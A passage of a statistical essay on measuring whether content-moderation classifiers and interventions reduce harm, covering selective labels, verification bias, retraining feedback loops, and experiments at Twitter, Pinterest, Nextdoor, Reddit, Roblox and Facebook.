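Regression to the mean affects cases that a service can observe twice. When the service blocks something, it cannot make the second observation. For example, a bank that stops a payment never learns whether the customer would have reported it as fraud.

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) gave this difficulty its name in machine learning. Its main example is bail. The court learns whether defendants come back for trial only if a judge releases them, because that outcome doesn't exist for those kept in jail. Judges release the defendants they think are safe, so the released defendants aren't a random sample, and a model's accuracy among them may be a poor guide to its accuracy among everyone else.

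The missing outcomes make it easier to test a stricter rule than a looser one. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, ran into this while advising a company on microlending (making very small loans). When a model would have refused a loan that a loan officer approved, the repayment records showed who was right, but there were no such records when the model would have approved a loan that the officer refused. Suppose the imagined service blocks every conversation that scores above 0.9. It can study a threshold of 0.8, because the conversations between 0.8 and 0.9 went ahead, but it can't study 0.95 in the same way. If 400 of its 1,300 blocked conversations scored between 0.9 and 0.95, the number that would have led to harm could be anywhere from 0 to 400. The records can therefore give the service reasons to tighten its threshold but very few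 to loosen it.

AI companies have one advantage over lenders. A reviewer can still read the blocked request and judge whether it broke the rules, but can't see what the user would have done with an answer.

Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a partial solution called contraction, which relies on some judges being more lenient than others. An analyst starts with the defendants whom the most lenient judges released and uses the model to remove the riskiest until the release rate matches a stricter judge's. The analyst can then compare how often the remaining defendants failed to return to court with how often those released by the stricter judge did. A service with one detector and one threshold can't use this method because it has no more lenient decision-maker to supply the starting group.

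Another standard correction is to weight cases by the inverse of their chance of being observed, as Pinterest does with its sampled posts. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, explain that this often fails here because some cases have no chance of being observed. With a fixed blocking threshold, this is true of every case above the threshold, and more data from below it cannot fix the problem without further assumptions.

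They propose using expert judgment where experts agree. They studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which calls to investigate and the county sees later outcomes only for the investigated calls. When staff almost always screen out a certain kind of call, the method treats their decision as the correct label. This is reasonable if the staff agree because they are right. But a fixed detector gives the same decision on the same input every time, whether or not it is right, so treating its consistent decisions as correct labels would bring back the same-detector outcome.

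### Checking only what the detector flagged

Many services also lack labels for items that score below the threshold, because their reviewers read only flagged items. If such a service blocks every flagged item, it observes outcomes only for the items it hasn't labeled.

Medical researchers call this second gap verification bias, which Colin Begg and Robert Greenes analyzed in 1983. It arises when patients who test positive are more likely than other patients to get the definitive test for the disease. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives a hypothetical example in which 500 people have a scan for cancer. Most of those with abnormal scans then have a biopsy, and few of the others do. The last column below scales each row up to everyone with that scan result.

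| Scan result | People | Biopsied | Cancers found | Cancers expected if all had biopsies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |
| Total | 500 | 115 | 55 | 117 |

Among the people who had biopsies, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, a recall of 91%. Scaled up to all 500 people, it would have caught about 67 of 117, or 57%. The false positive rate is distorted in a way that makes the scan look worse than it is. It appears to be 42% (25 of the 60 healthy people who had biopsies) but is about 9% after the same scaling. In the extreme case, reviewers at the imagined service read only the 1,300 flagged conversations. The detector then caught every harmful conversation they know about, so its recall appears to be 100%.

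Scaling up the rows is essentially the correction that Begg and Greenes proposed. It assumes that, among people with the same scan result, those who had biopsies were no more likely to have cancer than those who didn't. If doctors ordered biopsies for people with normal scans because they had worrying symptoms, the estimate of 50 missed cancers is too high. A service would likewise overestimate the number of conversations its classifier missed if reviewers read unflagged conversations only after a complaint. Precision is easier to estimate. According to *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, it stays unbiased as long as the decision to check a case depends only on the test result.

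The correction is also unstable when the checks find few missed cases. If the 40 biopsies had by chance found 2 cancers instead of 5, the corrected recall would be 77%, and with 8 it would be 45%. This is a serious limitation for rare harms. At the imagined service, where the true recall is 80%, reviewers would expect to find one harmful conversation among 5,000 random unflagged ones. There is a 37% chance that they would find none and estimate recall at 100%. If they found two, they would estimate it at 67%.

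Researchers have often overlooked verification bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found unrecognized verification bias in 26% of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980. A later review found the bias in 54% of 112 studies from major medical journals.

In some cases the bias makes a model look predictive when it does worse than chance on the unselected cases. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three models to predict from heart tracings which patients had a dangerous loss of blood flow to the heart. Doctors can confirm this only with an invasive test, so the training labels came from patients who had that test. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the models scored 0.74 to 0.77 among tested patients. Among untested patients, whom the researchers followed for serious heart problems over the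 next 30 days, they scored 0.38 to 0.48.

The likely reason is that doctors test a patient with a normal tracing only when something else alarms them, such as severe symptoms. A normal tracing can therefore be a sign of illness among tested patients, and a model will learn that pattern. The pattern reverses among untested patients. The 30-day outcome is an imperfect substitute for the invasive test, but random errors in it would pull a good model's score toward 0.5, not below it. The same thing could happen to a misuse detector if reviewers read bland conversations only when users had complained about them. A detector trained on those labels could learn to treat bland wording as suspicious.

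### Retraining on the detector's own catches

Engineers need labeled examples to update a detector, and the cases it has already caught are the easiest to get. Each version then helps determine what the next version trains on, so a small imbalance in the examples can grow with each update.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) modeled this with police patrols in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*. An urn contains balls of two colors, one for each of two areas. Each day the color of a randomly drawn ball decides where the only officer goes. The ball goes back in, and if the officer discovers a crime, another ball of that color goes in too. The area with more balls gets more visits, so the officer discovers more crimes there. When both areas have the same crime rate, the share of time the officer spends in each eventually settles at a random value whose distribution depends on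 the starting balls. When the rates are 10% and 11%, the officer ends up going only to the second area, with probability 1.

The researchers then used data from Oakland, California, which Kristian Lum and William Isaac had assembled in 2016 to show the same kind of feedback in PredPol, a commercial policing system. Given the estimated rates of drug use in two areas, 56.7% of patrols should have gone to the first, but the simulation sent 100% there. Giving crimes reported by residents the same weight as those found by police reduced the error but did not eliminate it. User reports could similarly reduce the error for a misuse detector.

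Ensign and colleagues corrected the model by discounting the crimes found in each area in proportion to how often the officer visits it. If 90% of visits go to one area, the model discards 90% of the crimes found there and 10% of those found in the other. In the simulations, patrols then settled near the right proportions. The correction assumes that the officer visits each area at least sometimes and finds crime at its true rate, and the researchers warn that it may fail when crime data are skewed. It would also fail for a detector if no one reviews the unflagged cases, because there would be no discoveries below the threshold to weight more heavily.

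This feedback can also distort the measured effect of an intervention. Suppose the 1,000 harmful conversations at the imagined service are half phishing and half investment scams, and the detector catches 450 phishing conversations and 350 investment scams. After engineers retrain it on an archive dominated by phishing, it catches 480 phishing conversations and 160 investment scams. Correct flags have fallen from 800 to 640, which looks like a 20% reduction in harm, although only the detector has changed. Phishing's share of correct flags has also risen from 56% to 75%, which would seem to justify training on even more of it.

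Retraining can go wrong when the data come from places where a policing model predicts crime, and also when they come from applicants whom a lending model rates as safe. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) proved in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* that a single round of retraining on accepted cases alone can put a model as far as possible from the one that full data would give, even if nobody changes their behavior in response to the model.

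In lending terms, the proof uses a population in which every applicant would repay. Nine in ten applicants belong to one group and the rest to another. The model has one adjustable number, which sets how strongly it favors the smaller group, and it can't favor the larger one. With repayment data for everyone, retraining would set this number to zero. But at any value above zero, the lender rejects the whole larger group and gets repayment data only from the smaller one. All of those loans are repaid, so retraining pushes the number to its maximum. The lender has no defaults and can't tell from its own records that the nine in ten applicants it rejects would also have repaid.

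Keeping old data does not solve the problem. In simulated lending over 400 rounds, a method that reused data from earlier versions did almost exactly as badly as training on the latest accepted applicants. Valdrighi and colleagues did better by assuming roughly the worst plausible repayment rate for each rejected applicant, which keeps the model within a limited distance of the right one. But to work out the worst plausible rate, the lender has to know how quickly repayment rates can change between similar applicants, which it can't learn from accepted applicants alone. In one experiment, the researchers estimated this from a small group of applicants the lender had accepted at random.

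*Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) cites a finding by Niki Kilbertus and colleagues that a lender that always applies a fixed threshold may never find the best policy, however often it retrains. The lender can learn it by accepting some applicants at random. A service could similarly withhold the intervention from a random share of the cases its detector flags.

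## Randomized experiments scored by the triggering classifier

A service that withholds its warning from a random share of flagged users is running a randomized experiment. Regression to the mean, a temporary rise in fraud or a change to the product then affects the warned and unwarned groups alike, so none of them distorts the comparison.

Randomization does not make the scoring of the outcome more accurate. Yang and Wang (2026) demonstrate this in *Benchmark Illusion* using a randomized trial of a literacy program for 5,494 first and second graders at 30 American schools. The original study, in which trained human raters scored the children's essays, found an effect size of 0.44 for writing on social studies. Yang and Wang had eight language models score the same essays by the same rubric, changing nothing else, and got effects from 0.19 to 0.35. A model's agreement with the human raters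 was a poor guide to how closely it matched the human estimate of the effect. Scores from gpt-oss-120b had the highest correlation with the human scores (0.73), but Gemma 3 27B, with a correlation of 0.65, came closest to the human estimate.

They also simulated a drug trial in which a model identifies side effects from patients' records and the true effect is 1.0. A model that mislabeled 15% of records at random gave an estimate of 0.62. A model with 94% accuracy gave an estimate of 0.37 because it missed 25% of the side effects among treated patients and 1% among the others. Another model with almost the same accuracy missed 3% among treated patients and 30% among the others, and its estimate was 1.43. The bias depends on how error rates differ between the groups, as the bias formula implies, and a warning can create such a difference by changing how people write.

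### Twitter's prompt to reconsider

Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico (2022), who all worked at Twitter at the time, tested a warning of this kind in *Reconsidering Tweets*. When someone was about to post an offensive reply in English to another user, the app displayed the text again and asked whether they wanted to review it first. The user could post it unchanged, edit it or delete it. The prompt appeared when Twitter's own classifier scored the reply at or above a preset threshold. The classifier was a language model trained on human-labeled tweets to recognize threats, sexual harassment and personal attacks. Users got at most two prompts a day.

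The experiment ran from February 26 to April 8, 2021, and enrolled 219,052 users. Twitter randomly assigned each user to one of two groups the first time they wrote a qualifying reply, so the classifier had selected both groups in the same way.

| Average per user | No prompts (109,551 users) | Prompts (109,501 users) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive replies sent | 6.20 | 5.80 | −6.4% |
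| All replies sent | 198.79 | 201.47 | +1.3% (not significant) |
| Tweets deleted after posting | 17.96 | 18.02 | +0.3% (not significant) |

Offensive replies fell by 0.40 per user (95% interval roughly 0.25 to 0.55), so chance is a poor explanation for the drop. But this is a same-detector outcome, because it counts every reply that reached the same threshold on the same classifier that triggered the prompt.

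This count could have shown that the prompt failed, and it could have risen if the prompt had made people angrier. Users were free to ignore the prompt, and they sent 69% of the prompted replies unchanged. The count also includes many replies that could not have triggered a prompt. Users in the control group wrote an average of 2.06 qualifying replies but sent an average of 6.20 offensive ones, probably in part because of the limit of two prompts a day.

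The experiment therefore shows that the prompts led people to send fewer replies that the classifier scores as offensive, but it is less clear whether people sent fewer replies that were actually offensive.

### What the precision check covers

Katsaros and colleagues had checked the classifier beforehand. They took a random sample of 2,500 qualifying tweets from one week, two months before the launch, and had five outside annotators judge each one alongside the tweet it answered. They obtained labels for 1,929 tweets, and in 95% of these cases most annotators judged the tweet toxic. They took this as satisfactory evidence that the classifier could identify offensive content, so they also used it to measure the results.

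With a precision of 95%, the classifier raised too few false flags to hide much of the effect. If its error rates stayed constant, the true fall was about 6.7% rather than the measured 6.4%.

But the annotators read only tweets that the classifier had flagged, so the check doesn't measure recall. They also read them before any user in the experiment had seen a prompt. Because the effect is so small, a slight change in recall would matter a great deal. At 95% precision, 5.89 of the control group's 6.20 flags per user were correct. If the prompts lowered recall from, say, 80% to just under 75%, correct flags would fall by 0.40 per user even if the number of offensive replies stayed the same.

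In *Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026), a language model labeled LinkedIn job postings as remote or not. It passed a precision check, but the remote jobs it missed tended to be better paid, so the estimated pay gap between remote and other jobs was nearly 40% too small. The labels define the groups in that study and the outcome at Twitter, but in both studies, checking the positive labels can't reveal which cases the model missed.

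### How much disguised wording could explain

Recall would fall if users learned to disguise their insults, and there is direct evidence that some did. Users revised 22% of the prompted replies before posting them. Katsaros and colleagues compared 100 random revised tweets from the first week with their original drafts, and judged 37% less offensive, 60% equally offensive and 3% more offensive. In 18% of all the revisions, the user had only disguised a profanity with asterisks or other substitutions, and in another 23% had changed nothing of substance.

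A person reading a disguised insult understands it just as well, but the classifier may no longer flag it. A rough ceiling on the damage comes from supposing that every disguised revision escaped. Users in the prompted group wrote 212,848 qualifying replies, so the number of disguised ones is about

212,848 × 22% × 18% ≈ 8,400

or 0.08 per user. That is a fifth of the drop of 0.40. Because 100 tweets is a small sample, the disguised share could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 27%, which puts the ceiling between 0.05 and 0.11. The real contribution is probably lower, since a classifier trained on tweets has presumably seen plenty of asterisks.

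Other responses account for most of the drop. Users cancelled 9% of the prompted replies, or about 0.17 per user. Outside annotators judged the posted versions of 1,113 revised tweets without seeing the drafts, and the majority rating was "not toxic" for 34% of them, which amounts to another 0.15 per user. Together these make up 0.32 of the 0.40 drop. The 0.17 and 0.15 are both probably a little high, because someone who cancels one insult may type another, and annotators would have judged about 5% of the drafts harmless anyway. But neither figure depends on how the classifier scores new wording.

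It is much harder to rule out that users learned to disguise their wording and did so in later replies. The prompted group went on to write fewer qualifying replies, an average of 1.94 per user against 2.06. In that group, 4.3% fewer users wrote a second qualifying reply and 12.9% fewer wrote a fifth. Katsaros and colleagues interpret this as a lasting change in behavior. But users who had learned from their first prompt to type the asterisks straight away would produce the same pattern. Their replies would score below the threshold and trigger no prompt, so there would be no revision to examine. To tell the two explanations apart, annotators would need to label random replies from both groups, including replies below the threshold.

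(The 0.12 fewer qualifying replies and the 0.32 add up to slightly more than the total drop, which is within the error of such rough figures.)

Twitter's users had little reason to evade the classifier, since they could dismiss the prompt and post anyway. They became more likely to post anyway with each new prompt. When an AI service blocks a request, the user has a much stronger reason to look for wording that gets through, so the low upper bound at Twitter may not apply to blocking.

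### Replies from people who saw no prompt

Katsaros and colleagues also looked at how people outside the experiment replied to the prompted tweets. Of the replies to users in the prompted group, 2.9% were offensive, compared with 3.1% of replies to the control group. They report this as a 5.8% decrease (p = 0.02).

The same classifier scored these replies, but the people who wrote them had seen no prompt and had less reason to change their wording, so the classifier's recall was more plausibly the same in both groups. The result is also evidence that disguised insults don't explain most of the drop, because someone who receives an insult with an asterisk in it has no obvious reason to answer more politely.

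This comparison is weaker evidence than the main result. The difference is about two replies in a thousand, and people outside the experiment might have copied the disguised spelling in the tweets they were replying to. Randomization also only partly protects the comparison, because a tweet must be posted before anyone can reply to it, and users in the prompted group cancelled some of their replies. If the cancelled replies were the ones most likely to provoke angry answers, the offensive share would fall even if the prompts changed none of the remaining conversations. That would still be a benefit of the prompt, but it wouldn't show that milder tweets had made other people more civil.

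### Pinterest's filter, scored twice

Twitter had no independent labels for a random sample of replies from both groups. *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pinterest experiment that came closer to having such labels. The experiment concerned two unnamed categories of content, not misuse of AI. The paper's examples of categories include recipes, gardening and AI-generated content.

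Pinterest runs hundreds of experiments at once and can't afford to have a language model label a fresh sample for every group in every one of them. Since January 2026 it has used a cheaper system, which now covers about 250 groups a day. A model scores every item from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to belong to a category, and the system divides the scores into ten equal ranges, called buckets. From a sample that a language model has already labeled for Pinterest's daily prevalence estimates, the system works out what share of views in each bucket really belongs to the category. It then applies those shares to each experimental group:

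estimated prevalence = sum over buckets of (bucket's share of the group's views × platform-wide prevalence in that bucket)

This is much better than counting flags. Suppose there were two buckets, and the category made up 1% of views in the low bucket and 50% in the high bucket. If 4% of a group's views were in the high bucket, its estimated prevalence would be 2.96%. A filter that removed the whole high bucket would reduce this by 66%, to 1%. The count of high-scoring views would fall by 100%, whatever those views contained.

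In the experiment, one group saw no items that scored 0.70 or more for the first category, and another saw no items that scored 0.10 or more for the second category. Xu and colleagues then estimated prevalence in two ways. They used the calibrated scores, which came from the same model that the filter used, and they had the language model label a sample from each group directly. The ranges in the table are 95% intervals.

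| | Control | Filtered | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| First category, direct labels | 3.61% (3.40–3.82) | 2.91% (2.72–3.10) | 19.4% |
| First category, calibrated scores | 3.81% (3.67–3.95) | 2.78% (2.64–2.92) | 27.0% |
| Second category, direct labels | 1.32% (1.20–1.43) | 1.01% (0.91–1.11) | 23.5% |
| Second category, calibrated scores | 1.36% (1.20–1.52) | 0.87% (0.70–1.04) | 36.0% |

The filters worked by either method, but the measured effect was larger with calibrated scores than with direct labels for both categories. In percentage points, the fall was about one and a half times as large.

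### Whether the gap is more than chance

For the first category, the two methods show falls of 1.03 and 0.70 percentage points, a gap of 0.33 points. If the errors in the four estimates are independent, the intervals imply a standard error of about 0.18 points for that gap, which puts the gap 1.9 standard errors from zero (p ≈ 0.06). For the second category, the gap is 0.18 points, or 1.3 standard errors (p ≈ 0.2). Neither gap alone is significant at the usual 5% level.

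That calculation is probably too cautious. Both groups' score-based estimates use the same calibration, so part of the calibration error cancels when one is subtracted from the other. With no calibration error, each gap would be about 2.3 standard errors (p ≈ 0.02). The gaps are also in the same direction, and combining them gives p ≈ 0.03 even with the cautious figures, if the errors for the two categories are independent. The evidence that the scores exaggerate the effect is suggestive but not conclusive.

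Three of the four score-based estimates lie within the 95% intervals of the direct labels, although Xu and colleagues state that all of them do. The fourth, 0.87% for the second category in the filtered group, is below the direct-label interval of 0.91% to 1.11%. The miss is minor, because the estimate's own interval overlaps that one. But it occurs in a filtered group, where the calibration is most likely to fail.

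### The assumption behind the calibration

The system assumes that views in a given bucket are equally likely to belong to the category in every experimental group. A filter can break this assumption. When it removes a high-scoring item, the recommender picks a replacement based on the same user's interests. The replacement may well be another item from the category that the model scores low. Low-scoring views in the filtered group would then belong to the category more often than low-scoring views across the platform, and the system would underestimate how much of the category remains.

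The second category is an extreme case because its threshold of 0.10 is also the top of the lowest bucket. If the filter removed everything it was supposed to, all the remaining views were in that bucket, and the formula gives the bucket's platform-wide prevalence regardless of what the group actually saw. It would have given the same 0.87% if the recommender had replaced the filtered items with harder-to-detect ones and the true figure had been 2%. The calibrated estimate is more realistic than the uncalibrated one, which is zero by construction, but it is also fixed in advance.

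The results fit this explanation better in the second category than in the first. In the second, 0.14 of the 0.18-point gap comes from the filtered group, as expected. In the first, 0.20 of the 0.33-point gap comes from the control group, where the filter removed nothing. That part must be due to chance or to some difference between the experiment's traffic and the platform's overall traffic.

Xu and colleagues have a reasonable case for the system. They emphasize that the two methods agree on the direction of the effect and, in their view, on its size. They also say Pinterest used this experiment to test the measurement, not to decide on a launch. The system's 95% interval contained the direct-label estimate in 92% of roughly 300 audits. Coverage below 95% is expected because the direct-label estimate has sampling error too. If both estimates were equally precise, even a perfectly calibrated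 system would reach only about 83%.

However, the audits compare levels of prevalence, while an experimenter usually wants the difference between two groups. If the system's estimates are slightly too high for the control group and slightly too low for the filtered group, the system can pass both audits and still exaggerate the effect. In the filtering experiment, three of the four estimates pass the audit's test, even though the estimated falls in prevalence are about 50% larger than those from direct labels.

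Two other Pinterest experiments show when the system can be trusted. One changed the icon for hiding or reporting an item, and so should not affect the items people see, and neither method detected a significant change. This is a useful check against false effects, but it hardly tests the assumption about buckets, because a new icon doesn't make the recommender replace anything.

The other experiment targeted a small part of the first category. Based on direct labels, prevalence was 3.83% in the control group and 3.67% in the treated group, which was not a statistically significant difference. The calibrated scores gave the same average difference of 0.16 percentage points, but Xu and colleagues found it highly significant because the estimate was consistently lower in the treated group from day to day. Their test keeps the calibration fixed, though, so it shows only that the mix of scores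 changed. If the calibration were wrong for the treated group, it would be wrong in the same direction every day, and running the experiment longer would make the result look more certain without correcting the error.

The direct labels can also be wrong. Xu and colleagues point out that the calibration inherits any errors in the language model's labels, so these errors don't affect the comparison between the two methods. The comparison therefore can't detect them.

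### Other interventions scored in more than one way

Several newer experiments report both a detector's count and a human judgment. In a trial with 100,000 members of the neighborhood network Nextdoor, Grüning and Katsaros (2026) tested a filter that hid posts and comments scoring 0.70 or more on Perspective API. They report in *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* that views of offensive posts, as scored by Perspective, fell by 95%. They rightly treat this figure only as a check that the filter was running.

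They also counted how often members reported a post they had viewed, and found no effect (p = 0.91). Reports are far too rare for this result to show that nobody minded the hidden posts. The filter removed about 0.08 offensive post views per member. If members would have reported one in a hundred of those, reports would have fallen by 0.0008 per member, which is less than the 0.004 difference between the two groups before the experiment began.

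In the Nextdoor trial, Grüning and Katsaros also used the triggering classifier, Perspective, to count the offensive posts and comments that members wrote. With a threshold of 0.60, they found no significant change. This outcome is easier to trust because the filter operated without notifying anyone, so members had no reason to start disguising their language.

Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) used several measures in *Taming toxic talk*, an experiment with 893 users in seven Reddit communities. They invited users to talk with a chatbot about their behavior if moderators had removed one of their comments and Perspective had scored that comment as toxic. Requiring both signals made a false positive less likely. They then randomly assigned the users who agreed to either a chatbot group or a control group, so regression to the mean should affect both groups alike.

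The researchers measured toxicity over the following four weeks with Perspective and recorded whether moderators removed more of each user's comments. In the second part of the experiment, they also tracked account suspensions. None of these measures showed a significant effect. The conversations looked more promising, as 34% of those in the second part included some self-reflection. An evaluation based on what users told the chatbot could therefore have reached a much more favorable conclusion.

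Agreement on a null result is only weak evidence that Perspective's errors were the same in all groups. The experiment was also small, with 893 people. If their behavior varied as much as that of users at Twitter, the standard error would be about 19% of the average, and the experiment could not reliably detect an effect of 6%.

Results from the gaming platform Roblox are more informative about evasion because two different measures both fell. Roblox (2026) reports that notifications and time-outs for breaking the chat rules reduced filtered messages by 5% and penalties arising from abuse reports by 6%. If players had merely learned to evade the filter by changing their spelling, filtered messages would have fallen while other players kept reporting the abuse. The similar size of the two falls suggests that behavior improved. The second measure isn't wholly independent, since Roblox staff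 or systems still decide which reports deserve a penalty.

Northeastern University's *Longer suspensions on platforms like Roblox could help curb bad behavior* describes two further experiments with a similar pattern of results. Players given longer suspensions on Roblox broke the rules again less often, got fewer penalties, and were reported less by other players. Suspended players can't offend, but playing time fell by at most 2%, so time away from the platform can explain only a little of this unless the falls in reports and penalties were equally small.

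## Studies that compare cases just above and below the threshold

A company that is unwilling to withhold an intervention from flagged material for an experiment can still use cases just below its threshold as a comparison group. If the imagined service warns users at a score of 0.9, a conversation that scores 0.901 triggers a warning and one that scores 0.899 doesn't, although the two are probably about equally harmful. In a regression discontinuity design, researchers compare users just above and just below the threshold and attribute any sudden difference in their later behavior to the warning.

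### Measuring the jump

Suppose an analyst takes each user's first conversation that scores between 0.85 and 0.95, then counts that user's harmful conversations over the following month. Users at 0.94 probably behave worse than users at 0.86 with or without a warning, so comparing average counts above and below the 0.9 threshold would mislead. The analyst fits one line to the users below the threshold and another to those above it, giving the most weight to users closest to it. If the first line reaches 0.50 harmful conversations per user at 0.9 and the second starts at 0.40, the estimated effect of the warning is 0.10 fewer harmful conversations per user. Regression to the mean doesn't create this jump, because users at 0.899 and 0.901 have almost equally extreme scores and should fall back by about the same amount.

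The threshold often doesn't settle who gets the intervention. Staff may warn some users below it after a complaint and exempt some above it. Suppose the share of users warned rises from 20% just below the threshold to 70% just above, and harmful conversations fall by 0.05 per user. The "fuzzy" version of the design divides one jump by the other:

effect = jump in the outcome ÷ jump in the share treated = −0.05 ÷ 0.50 = −0.10

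The threshold changed the treatment of only half the users, so that half must account for the whole fall. This assumes that crossing the threshold affects later behavior only by making a warning more likely.

The analyst used each user's first score near the threshold. The highest score would show whether a user ever crossed the threshold, but using it can bias the estimate, because an early warning can change later scores and therefore which users have a maximum close to the threshold. *Maximum Scores and Treatment Feedback in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Hait, 2026) gives an example in which a treatment that cuts the risk of a bad outcome by four percentage points appears to raise it by one. More data would not remove this bias, but using the first score avoids it if early and late treatment have the same effect.

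### Facebook's deleted comments

Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2023), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, applied the fuzzy design to 412 million public comments that American adults wrote on Facebook from June to August 2022. A classifier scored each comment for violence and incitement. Above one threshold, Facebook hid the comment, so people saw it only if they chose to display all comments. Above a higher threshold, Facebook deleted the comment immediately and warned its author. Recent offenders also could not post for a day, and the researchers excluded that day from the follow-up period.

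For each user, the researchers took the first comment that scored within five percentage points of a threshold. They then measured how much the user posted afterward and how many of the user's later comments Facebook hid or deleted (which they call "interventions"). The table gives the effect of deletion on first offenders, with 95% intervals.

| Follow-up | Change in later interventions | Change in comments |
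|---|---|---|
| 7 days | −0.117 (−0.151 to −0.084) | −4.55 (−6.00 to −3.11) |
| 14 days | −0.144 (−0.197 to −0.090) | −5.72 (−9.25 to −2.19) |
| 21 days | −0.196 (−0.270 to −0.123) | −3.95 (−9.38 to 1.48) |
| 28 days | −0.192 (−0.291 to −0.092) | −1.99 (−10.12 to 6.14) |

Users just below the deletion threshold averaged 0.23 interventions and about 13 comments in the first week. Relative to those averages, deletion cut interventions by about half and comments by about a third.

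Deletion also affected the discussion where the comment had appeared. In threads with 20 or fewer comments at that point, it reduced later interventions by 0.95, from about 1.5 in threads where the comment fell just below the threshold. When the original author's comments were excluded, the reduction was 0.88 (95% interval 0.22 to 1.53). Deletion had no significant effect in longer threads.

Hiding a comment had no significant effect on anything the researchers measured. For first offenders, interventions over seven days changed by 0.007, with an interval from −0.011 to 0.026.

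### Fewer violations, or fewer caught

Comparing users just above and below the threshold deals with selection, since the two groups should be alike at the start. It doesn't ensure that Facebook catches the same share of later violations in both groups. The warning tells users that their comment broke the rules and that another violation could lead to a restriction. Some will make fewer threats, and others will learn which wordings Facebook catches. Some users near the threshold had probably written something harmless, such as a joke about killing someone. If they stop making such jokes, the number of interventions will fall even though real violations haven't changed.

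Part of the fall in interventions occurred because users wrote less, which doesn't depend on detection. If each comment had been as likely as before to draw an intervention, a 35% drop in comments would have cut interventions by 0.08, about two thirds of the first week's fall of 0.117. The remaining third reflects a drop in the share of comments that drew an intervention, from roughly 1.8% to 1.3%. If every intervention was correct, a drop in recall from 80% to about 60% would be enough to explain that change.

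*Who, Why, and How* (2026), a study of post removals on Reddit, makes a similar adjustment by dividing later moderation actions against users by how much they posted. This accounts for changes in posting volume but still measures behavior by what moderators catch.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that deletion had a lasting effect on rule-breaking and only a temporary one on commenting. But the figures in the table are totals for the whole follow-up period. If users had commented less for a week and then behaved exactly as before, the totals would stay at about −0.12 interventions and −4.6 comments. Those values lie inside all the later intervals except the 21-day one for interventions, where −0.12 falls just outside. The estimates are still more consistent with some lasting change, and among repeat offenders the fall in interventions also grew, from 0.107 after 7 days to 0.277 after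 28. However, the groups shrink as the follow-up lengthens, so the rows don't describe quite the same people.

If the effect on interventions did outlast the effect on commenting, a smaller share of users' comments drew interventions, so posting less can't fully explain the drop. Users may have behaved better, or they may have become better at disguising bad behavior.

A better reason to think that behavior improved is that Facebook also acts on user reports, and a reader may still report a threat that gets past the classifier. However, the researchers don't separate interventions triggered by reports from those triggered by classifier scores. If both kinds had fallen by similar proportions, as filtered messages and report-based penalties did at Roblox, evasion would be a less likely explanation.

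The count also includes hidden comments, so a threat that its author softens just enough to avoid deletion will probably still score above the lower threshold for hiding and be counted. The author can keep a comment out of the count only by getting its score below that threshold, and isn't told when a comment is hidden.

The strongest evidence comes from other people in the thread. Facebook showed them no sign that it had deleted anything, so they could not have learned from the deletion what gets caught, yet their comments also triggered fewer interventions. Other people posted about 7 fewer comments per thread, so part of the drop may be because the deleted comment was no longer there to reply to, as with Twitter's cancelled replies. The effect is also surprisingly large, given that the comparison comments just below the threshold were already hidden from most readers. The interval is wide,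 so the true effect could be much smaller.

The null result for hiding fits both explanations. Grüning and Katsaros note that Facebook notified authors when it removed a comment but not when it hid one, so hiding could neither deter them nor teach them to evade detection. In an earlier Nextdoor trial with 100,000 members, they tested a filter that hid comments only after someone had reported them. The filter cut views of offensive comments by only 12%, and other members reported the filtered group's own posts and comments about as often as the control group's. The Facebook result at least shows that the count of interventions doesn't automatically fall when a comment crosses a threshold.

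### What the robustness tests cover

The study's appendix reports several standard tests. The researchers found no sign of an unusual number of comments just below a threshold, which might appear if commenters were adjusting their wording to stay under it. They also repeated the analysis on interventions and comments from before the scored comment, when deletion could not yet have had an effect, and found no significant differences. The results held when they slightly widened or narrowed the range of scores.

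These are good tests of whether the users were comparable to begin with, but none of them checks whether Facebook caught the same share of violations afterward. The test for adjusted wording examines the comment that led to the warning, so it can't detect anything the user learned from that warning.

A study of speeding fines shows how people can change what the authorities record about them without such a test detecting it. *Sanctions, Evasion, and Deterrence* (Gauriot and Wisniewska, 2026) compared drivers caught just before and just after Queensland, Australia, raised its penalties on July 1, 2022. Drivers 11 or 12 km/h over the limit then got three penalty points instead of one, and a larger fine. A vehicle's owner can avoid the points by naming someone else as the driver. After the change, more owners did this when the vehicle had been caught by a mobile camera, which may photograph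 a car only from behind.

The vehicle owners were changing whose record an offense went on, which Gauriot and Wisniewska distinguish from manipulating the variable that determines the penalty. Counting repeat offenses by name could therefore make it look as if the penalties had reformed drivers who had only passed on their points. To avoid this, the researchers measured reoffending with fixed cameras, which photograph the driver from the front. Reoffending fell by 4.6 percentage points, or 13%, among drivers who faced both more points and higher fines. A Facebook user can't assign a comment to someone else but can reword it to evade the classifier, and the platform has no comparable check unless someone reads the comments it left up.

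### One threshold, and one alternative

The estimates apply only to cases near the threshold, which *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes as a general limitation of the design. People who write borderline threats may respond to a deletion differently from people who write explicit ones. The company therefore can't use the Facebook result to estimate how much rule-breaking its deletions prevent overall, or what would happen if it moved the threshold a long way. The estimate from the fuzzy version is narrower still, because it covers only comments whose treatment depended on which side of the threshold they fell.

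The study also compares deletion with hiding, since Facebook had already hidden most comments just below the deletion threshold. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues note that deletion could have a larger effect compared with doing nothing. Hiding had no measurable effect at its own, lower threshold, but it might have one on comments with scores near the deletion threshold.

### An outcome the classifier did not produce

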